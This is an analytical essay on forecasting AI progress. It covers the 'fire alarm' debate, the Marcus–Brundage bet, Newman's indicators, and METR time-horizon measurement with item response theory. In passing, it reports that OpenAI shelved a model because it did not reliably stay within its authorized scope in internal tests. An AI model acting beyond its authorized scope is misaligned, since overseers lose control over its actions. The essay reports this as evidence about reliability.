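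A forecaster could still have learned something from how AI passed. Most entrants in the 2016 competition had hand-coded the knowledge that the published examples required, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. The systems that later passed were large language models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and then on some similar sentences. Their success was good evidence that a general method was improving fast, whereas the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 used methods that were good for little else.

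### Will anyone agree on a sign?

In the same essay, Yudkowsky made the wider claim that no sign short of AGI itself will get people to agree that AGI is near. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke but makes it socially safe to get up and leave. In a 1968 experiment, 75% of students responded when alone in a room filling with smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it.

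He expects AI to produce only ambiguous evidence, because people can always argue about what a result means. We are bad at judging how hard tasks are for machines, and the impressive tasks that AI manages first tend to be the ones whose difficulty we overestimated most. So whenever AI passes a test, people can say the task was easier than it looked.

The record supports him so far. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists several warning signs proposed by Etzioni, an AI researcher sceptical of the risk, including self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. AI beat the schemas, and hardly anyone took it as a warning. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* makes the same point about earlier proposed signs in general, but adds that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as having some features of an alarm.

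Grace (2021), who also led the AI Impacts surveys, disagrees with the fire alarm comparison. People often ignore real fire alarms, and she doubts that an alarm's main function is to create common knowledge. She thinks metaphorical alarms are neither common nor important, and worries more about people holding back because everyone around them is holding back. People came to worry about climate change and the ozone layer without any single moment when it became acceptable to do so. But the world's slow response to COVID-19 suggests gradual warnings don't always work.

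Another reply is that a researcher can reasonably ignore near-term passes. If he thinks AGI needs several discoveries that nobody has made, he will take a surprising result mostly as evidence that one task was easy. That view is coherent, but he should then say which result would change his mind, because otherwise no evidence could count against his view.

I think Yudkowsky is mostly right about agreement, but a forecaster can change her forecast before others agree if a result is more likely on one view than on the other.

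### Bets and surveys

Public bets put the method on record, because somebody has to name tasks and a deadline. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published theirs on 30 December 2024. Gary Marcus is a well-known AI sceptic, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They bet at 10:1 odds on a list of tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier essays. The list includes:

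- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

The early items are close to what Yudkowsky asked for, since they are ordinary professional work done reliably. The later ones are hard for humans, and judging them takes taste. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to convert arbitrary proofs before 2030. The bet is still open in October 2026, with nearly fifteen months to run.

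In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that AI would not get A grades on five out of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of the exams, and about two months later GPT-4 got an A on it.

The AI Impacts surveys contain similar misses. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots were doing it by the end of 2022. They expected AI to drive trucks by about 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Forecasts like these can at least be checked, unlike the same researchers' answers when AI Impacts asked how long their subfield had taken to reach its current state and what fraction of the way it had come.

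More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert had forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. A model had already scored 33%. This is a different sort of mistake from the others, since the expert could have avoided it by looking up the current score. (Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies timelines, has also had a forecast overtaken early.)

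Some forecasters overestimate AI, so collecting only the sceptics' errors gives a lopsided picture. *2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts for that year, and the optimists did badly. One gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would in 2025 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but none did. The paper also rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false.

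### Newman's fast and slow scenarios

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, published in early 2025, Steve Newman wrote the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend and looked for where they differ. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI gets very good at neat problems with clear answers, but these are only part of most jobs, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as smartphones did. In the fast scenario, AI speeds up its own development and learns to handle messy work. Even then, Newman finds it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

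This meets the requirement that the short and long views predict different results. On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. He gave few numerical thresholds, so the grades below are rough.

| Indicator of the fast path | Grade in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Met, on one company's own figures |
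| Reasoning improves across many kinds of task | Met in maths, mixed elsewhere |
| AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat window | Partly met |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Not shown |
| Agents come into widespread use | Partly met |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Partly met |
| Adoption spreads beyond early adopters | Slow |
| A larger model brings broad gains | Broad gains, but size unclear |
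| Data-centre spending grows geometrically | Met |
| At least one major breakthrough a year | Unclear |

Predictions about spending are the easiest to check. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before. Maths also advanced quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that a model had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

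Newman thought the effect of AI on AI research was the most important question but doubted that outsiders could see it. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

AI agents have done less well on work without clear answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. AI is therefore doing longer work outside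 the chat window, but often under human supervision.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on the firms surveyed and the measure used. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* says that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that AI use among US firms generally rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Newman allowed for this kind of lag between ability and adoption.

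The news on robustness was mostly bad. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This suggests that agents were not yet dependable, although exceeding authorized scope is different from falling for a scam, which was one of Newman's worries.

The last two grades depend on things that companies rarely disclose. Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That steady rise could include a breakthrough or consist only of many small improvements.

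This is not Newman's full fast scenario, because several indicators lag in the year when, by his rule, nearly all should have moved. It is even less like his slow scenario, in which spending might fall back and AI would at most double the speed of AI research. The list may also have missed the crucial development, because it had no indicator for a dispute between two commenters over how much AI could speed up research. One gave about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster, and suspected that this would barely change Newman's forecast. The other replied that computing power and judgment limit research more than labour does, so AI could at most double the pace.

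Newman's second list is closer to Yudkowsky's question because its tasks are unimpressive. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* describes everyday work that AI seemed likely to struggle with, such as planning a child's summer around camps, friends and family schedules. But the list has no deadline or pass mark, so nobody can say whether its predictions have failed.

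### What AI researchers would watch

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of these, 22 discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view. The target event was AI becoming able to contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced AI models.

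Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor in China named writing 10,000 lines of code with every line correct, which is almost the same as the task in Marcus and Brundage's bet. Several people said they would watch METR's time horizon. One researcher at an AI company thought a horizon of 40 hours might be five doublings away, at about four months each, which would put it around spring 2027. METR's May 2026 figure for the best model it had measured was at least 16 hours, less than two doublings short of 40 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

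In five interviews, people mentioned demonstrations that something is possible. One person would be impressed if an AI trained a small language model on its own, even if it couldn't do so reliably. In three interviews, people mentioned researchers' productivity, and one gave a tenfold gain as an example. Others would watch whether AI can tell good research ideas from bad ones, or whether companies keep their best models for internal use.

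The participants disagreed about how hard the remaining progress will be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder. For someone who shares that view, another record score on a coding test is weak evidence, and a test of judging ideas would be much more informative. The sample was small and not random (182 people were invited), so the responses show what informed people think of rather than how common each opinion is.

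### When AI keeps passing early

Suppose twenty experts each name a task that they are 95% sure AI won't manage within two years. If their confidence is well calibrated, AI should manage about one of the twenty tasks in that time. If it manages six, the experts were probably overconfident, and a forecaster should trust their next set of confident predictions less. She can draw this conclusion without deciding anything about AGI.

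Drawing a conclusion about timelines from early passes is harder, because AI may be progressing faster than the experts thought, or the tasks may have been easier than they thought. Six independent passes, each three times as likely if timelines are short, would multiply her odds of short timelines by 729. But if one new technique was responsible for all six, as language models were for several tests of language, she should multiply her odds by a number closer to three.

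It also matters which tasks AI passes early. The biggest surprises of 2025 and 2026 came in maths and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, so these surprises are weaker evidence about managers' jobs than about programmers' jobs.

Suppose a forecaster expected AI to pass the bookkeeping test in 2028 and replace the accountants in 2034, but AI passes the test in 2026. If she still expects replacement to come six years after the test, she should move that forecast to 2032. If she decides that bookkeeping was easier than she thought and that the rest of the job is as hard as ever, she can keep the forecast at 2034, which makes the lead time eight years.

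## Placing tasks at the edge of what AI can do

Experts often misjudge what AI will be able to do, but a forecaster can also measure what it can do today and project that forward. She gives current systems a large set of tasks and looks for the ones they manage about half the time. Exam designers have worked on the same problem for decades, because they also have to tell test-takers apart with a limited number of questions. Their theory explains why tasks at the edge are so useful, and why a fixed set doesn't stay useful for long.

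### Why even odds are best

*Item response theory* gives every question in a test, or "item", its own difficulty. It assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and that difficulty, along an S-shaped curve known as a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a is 1, a model has about a 5% chance of succeeding at a task three units above its ability and about a 95% chance at one three units below.

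A result reveals a lot about ability if a small rise in ability would change the chance of success by a lot. That change is aP(1 − P) per unit of ability. Luck blurs the result, and the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, P(1 − P), measures how much. Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the *item information*:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information a task provides, P(1 − P), is greatest when the probability of success, P, is 50%. It is 0.25 at that point, 0.0475 at 5%, and 0.0099 at 1%, so one task at 50% provides as much information as about five tasks at 5% or twenty-five at 1%. The values at 95% and 99% are the same as those at 5% and 1%, so saturation reduces a test's information as much as a floor effect does.

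Suppose an AI takes twenty accounting tasks, each with a discrimination of 1. If the results are independent, the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the tasks' total information. With a 50% chance of success on every task, the standard error is 0.45 units. With a 1% chance on every task, it is 2.25 units, which is almost as large as the difference in ability between a 1% chance and a 10% chance.

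A capability test measures a model's ability on the day of the test, but a forecaster is trying to predict a date. Even a perfect measurement of today's ability won't change her forecast if people with short and long timelines already agree about what AI can do today. Measurements become useful when those people disagree about how fast ability will rise, because two good measurements a year apart can show whose forecast was closer.

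### How METR measures a time horizon

To use this theory on AI, somebody has to decide how difficult each task is. METR uses the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original version, which had 170 tasks: 66 steps lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. These are some of them:

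| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data from one format to another, working from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR then timed people with an average of about five years of relevant experience on the tasks, and their attempts added up to 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

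Next, AI agents tried each task about eight times. METR turned each result into a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance, and fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic curve, t is the time the task takes a human, β is the slope, and h is the model's fitted time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. This is the formula exam designers use, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. Exam designers normally estimate an item's difficulty from test-takers' results, but METR fixes it in advance from human time.

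The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. On average, the horizon doubled every 207 days.

How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who had picked one of these tasks for its length would have had about a one in three chance of getting one where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

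Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems using a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model released while the frontier is crossing the flat range can be mistaken for a breakthrough.

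The human timings add their own uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so I trust the trend much more than any one model's horizon. But the trend could also be off if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

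### Running out of hard tasks

A measured trend is useful only while the best models still fail some of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Humans had been timed on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. Using the new collection, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729.

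Changing the tasks also changed METR's results for old models. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Models then became too capable for the larger collection to measure well. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. As the item information formula predicts, when a model succeeds at nearly every task, only a few tasks help locate its ability. An error on one or two of them can move the estimate by hours.

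This rapid progress on the hard tasks overtook one of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. On 14 January, she predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*). The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

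In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. The 12-hour estimate was still below her forecast, but with ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. By May, the estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos had already passed her 20th percentile for December.

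She also questions whether horizons that long mean much. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project usually breaks down into smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing the others. If so, the horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project still rely on a shared understanding of the whole project.

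The same thing happened with a different set of tests, in which the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that horizons on such tests could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. Because the model was close to saturating their tests, the researchers were more confident only in a wider range, 8 minutes to an hour, which is still above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

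METR has since changed what it measures. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

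That last result is a floor effect, since the score can't distinguish a model that came nowhere near a useful design from one that nearly produced one. In May, METR's coding tasks were too easy, and by November it also had a judgment task that was too hard to show improvement.

### How long a task stays near the boundary

How quickly a test becomes too easy for AI depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve is steep, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing a task to nearly always completing it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, success rises slowly on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide.

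One study tested how task length affects AI success at ordinary office work, using over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Forty-one language models wrote answers to examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work rated them. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% passed overall. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) were only 0.27 lower, which is the difference between a 60% chance and about 53%. In METR's original data, they were 1.08 lower.

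It isn't obvious why the slopes differ by a factor of four. METR's tasks include very short ones that models almost always get right, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest, METR's slope only fell to 0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the office curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. The team thinks the main reason is probably that METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite answer, whereas office tasks are more varied. Their study also gave each model all the information it needed and asked for at most 700 words. A week-long job that fits those limits may have lost much of what made it long, which I suspect explains some of the office curve's flatness.

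Time horizons can make progress look faster than it is when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. With a flat curve, a slight improvement on tasks of every length greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. On the office tasks, the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

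The slope and the doubling time determine how long a task stays near the boundary. Each time the horizon doubles, the log-odds of success on a given task rise by 0.30 times the slope. To go from a 20% to an 80% chance of success, the log-odds must rise by 2.77.

| Tasks | Slope per tenfold length | Doubling time | Doublings from 20% to 80% | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 0.27 | 2.7 months | 34 | 7.7 years |
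| METR's tasks | 1.08 | 131 days | 8.5 | 3.1 years |

The three years in the second row may be too long. Kwa and colleagues report that models' horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, which implies a curve roughly twice as steep for a single model. The estimate would then be closer to a year and a half.

A flat curve makes each result less informative, though it may help a test last longer. Suppose the horizon will double six times in the next two years if timelines are short and three times if they are long. For a task placed midway between the two predicted horizons, a slope of 1.08 gives AI a 62% chance of passing if timelines are short and 38% if they are long. With a slope of 0.27, the chances are 53% and 47%. Starting from even odds, the expected information from one result is about 0.04 bits with the steeper slope and less than 0.003 bits with the flatter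 one. The slope corresponds to the discrimination a, which the formula squares, so a curve four times as steep gives sixteen times as much information.

A forecaster using office tasks would therefore need about sixteen of them to match one software task. This could still work, since companies have plenty of office tasks, but she shouldn't pick a single one and wait for AI to pass it.

### Adding harder tasks as AI improves

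Test designers can try to keep up with AI progress by choosing a kind of task whose difficulty they can raise at will. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks an AI to rebuild an existing computer program. The AI can read the program's documentation and run the program, but it can't see the code. The designers make the task harder by choosing a bigger program, and programs range from a few dozen lines of code to, in principle, the tens of millions in an operating system.

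Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, said in an interview published by Epoch AI that AI could fully rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI help. The best systems had not finished the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines, in runs of up to about a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). His best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens. He had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before he could release it.

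Adjustable difficulty lets a designer make a test harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will last. It also changes only one kind of difficulty. MirrorCode specifies exactly what the finished program must do, and an AI can keep checking its work against the original program. A larger program takes longer to write but doesn't require the AI to work out what a customer wants. A forecaster trying to predict when AI will replace a company's programmers could see AI complete larger and larger programs for years and learn little about that part of the job.

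Designers can also find out early whether a test is too easy. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests first releasing a few of the harder tasks from a planned benchmark. If models solve them, the designers can work on something else instead of spending six months on a test that is obsolete when it comes out. He thinks that if somebody tries for half a day to get an AI to do a useful task and fails, that task could be the basis for a benchmark.

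Burnham is more optimistic about benchmarks than most. He points out that GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, by which time a new generation of reasoning models had worked through most of it. He also argues that a test that models saturate on the day of release is still informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. I think this is right for someone who wants to know what AI can do now, but someone who needs an indicator for next year will need a new test.

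With a large bank of tasks, a designer can choose each task based on how the model did on the last one. Some computer-based exams for people already work this way. The examiner starts with a task of medium difficulty, then moves to a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure, which keeps the chance of success near 50%. If success depended only on difficulty, each result would halve the remaining range, and eight tasks would be enough to find the edge among METR's 228. Because luck and uneven abilities also affect the results, it takes more than eight tasks, but still far fewer than all 228.

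Adaptive testing saves a lot of effort on tasks like picking out the shell script, which a model with a 12-hour horizon will almost certainly get right. It doesn't fix a shortage of hard tasks. An adaptive test of Claude Mythos Preview would have moved quickly to the five tasks of 16 hours or more and then run out of hard tasks. The method also requires knowing how difficult each task is for AI, and GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks shows that the time a task takes humans isn't enough to determine this.

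### Seeing progress below the floor

When every model scores zero on a test, repeated attempts can show whether any of them is getting closer. METR currently does six runs per task. A model with a 1% chance at a task will fail all six about 94% of the time, so it will usually look the same as a model with no chance. In a hundred runs, it will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If a later model has a 5% chance, it should succeed about five times in a hundred, and the forecaster can see an improvement that probably wouldn't have shown up in six runs.

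In Cotra's account, Claude Opus 4.6 did four of the 19 long tasks reliably and 14 at least sometimes. A forecaster who looked only at reliable successes would have seen a hard test with plenty of room for improvement.

Extra attempts are expensive on tasks that take an AI hours, and one success in a hundred attempts is no use to an employer who can't tell which attempt succeeded. But that one success is still useful as an early sign, because it shows that the AI's chance of completing the task is no longer zero.

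Partial credit can help in the same way. If an AI has to reconcile twelve months of accounts and gets ten right, all-or-nothing scoring gives it zero, then full marks a year later when it gets all twelve right. Mertens and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that some apparent leaps in AI ability come partly from all-or-nothing scoring.

Researchers can also *fine-tune* a model, giving it a little extra training on similar tasks before testing it again. If a few examples raise its score from zero to 30%, it probably had most of the necessary skills already and lacked only the format or some habit. If the score stays at zero, the model may be further from having the skill, or the training may have been poor. A jump after thousands of examples is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a trick that works only on that kind of question. The systems that beat the Winograd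 schemas had trained on many similar questions, and their success didn't show that they had common sense.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Since individual tests wear out, a forecaster who wants a long record of progress has to join old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the same logistic curve, treating a whole benchmark as if it were a single exam question:

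score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination. Suppose one model takes two benchmarks that both have an α of 1. A score of 73% on the older benchmark puts the model's capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 12% on the newer one puts it two units below, so the newer benchmark is three units harder. This places a later model that takes only the newer benchmark on the same scale as an earlier model that took only the older one. Epoch AI fits the values for all the models and benchmarks together.

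On the index's current scale, GPT-4 (released March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. No single benchmark could have covered that span, because a test that GPT-4 could partly do would have been saturated long before Astra. The index can therefore show whether progress over several years has been steady, but forecasters still need particular tasks to learn what a model at 167 can do that a model at 150 can't.

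The index is based on little data by the standards of human testing. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that it covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and that most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. An exam board may have answers from thousands of people to each of hundreds of questions.

### Scales without a natural unit

Lewis makes the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, as a degree Celsius does for heat. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better. If he is right, nobody can tell from these graphs whether AI progress is speeding up.

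The Epoch index uses a logistic curve to set the size of each step, so going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would change the step sizes but have little effect on the order of the models. Designers also aim new benchmarks at current models. In 2024 they produced many tests of multi-step reasoning just as companies released models trained for it, so some of the apparent acceleration that year may have come from the tests.

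Time horizons are measured in real units, but they don't seem to measure ability on a linear scale. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, has one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that step would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may partly reflect how people work, because the time we need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for us. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software.

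The curve fitting can also produce odd results. When Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about a quarter. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A defender of time horizons could reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so an AI that does tasks twice as long may well be about twice as useful, however intelligent we judge it to be. Lewis grants that this reading isn't crazy. But it would make the horizon a measure of economic value, so the tasks should resemble paid work more closely than METR's tidy software problems do.

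The objection matters most when somebody claims that progress has changed speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's benchmark index, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure assumes that a point on the index represented the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. It also says that the published report omits most of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't examine the assumption.

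I find Lewis convincing about rates, but a test near the edge of what AI can do doesn't need a unit of ability. The forecaster only needs to know how likely AI is to pass the test under each view of the timeline. If she asks whether an AI will rebuild a particular 100,000-line program by next December, people with different views of the timeline can each give a probability without having to say how much cleverer the AI will have become.

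## Tasks that humans find hard, and puzzles that humans find easy

Many well-known AI tests use tasks that humans find hard. But AI doesn't necessarily acquire skills in the same order as people, so a system that can do research mathematics may not be able to run an office. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 98% on a set of research-level maths problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

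### Why AI learns in a different order

Few people can do research mathematics, partly because few people spend ten years studying it. Other tasks are hard because our working memory is limited. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head takes only primary-school methods, but hardly anyone can keep track of all the digits. Seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we don't notice how complicated they are (Moravec's paradox).

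How hard a task is for AI depends on things other than how hard humans find it, such as how much relevant data exists, whether a computer can check the answers, and whether anyone has found a method that works. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) describes what changed for AI in mathematics. Three years earlier, a chatbot asked for the seventh digit of 23/145 would guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Now it passes the calculation to a program that does arithmetic. Companies also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the answers that a computer can verify. For proofs, the verifier is often Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

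A computer can check only some of an accountant's work. It can check whether the books match the bank statement, but not whether it was wise to press a loyal customer for a late payment. That decision takes no rare talent, yet training a model to make it well is probably much harder than training one to match the books to the statement.

### Why the first impressive feats mislead

Yudkowsky argues that AI's first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty we overestimated most, and a small example shows why. Suppose a forecaster lists thirty impressive tasks and guesses that AI needs an ability of 100, on some scale, to do any of them. Her guesses are right on average, but ten of the tasks really need 80, ten need 100 and ten need 120. When AI's ability rises from 70 to 80, it does the first ten, and she concludes that it has reached 100, which is 20 too high. If the tasks had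 really needed 98, 100 and 102, her estimate would have been only 2 too high.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about early AI. If a program did something impressive-sounding in 1974, it was because the task had some easy solution, not because AI was amazingly good then.

Even if she picked the task at random, a surprisingly high score could mean that AI is better than she thought or that the task is easier. If her uncertainty about each is independent and follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the share of the surprise that she should credit to AI:

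share credited to AI = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_D²)

Here σ_A and σ_D are the standard deviations of her estimates of AI's ability on the check date and of the task's difficulty. Suppose she expects a score of 12% and AI gets 88%, which is a surprise of four units on the logistic scale that exam designers use. If σ_A and σ_D were equal, she should raise her estimate of AI's ability by two units and lower her estimate of the task's difficulty by two. If σ_D was three times σ_A, she should raise her estimate of AI's ability by only a tenth of the surprise, or 0.4 units.

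Tasks that humans find hard often resemble the second case, because before AI attempts one, people have little evidence of its difficulty except how hard it is for them. Scores from earlier models help because they show how difficult the task is for AI.

Chess and Go show how much the credit can vary. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules its programmers had tuned with help from strong players. Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue mostly showed that a machine can play superb chess without techniques that generalize easily.

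Go has far too many possible moves for that approach. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that learned from human games and from playing against themselves. Yudkowsky took the win partly as a sign that existing AI methods would go further towards generality than he had expected. It also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because he had expected the brain's general learning ability to be especially hard to match at Go. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero supported his view of the methods, since it learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules.

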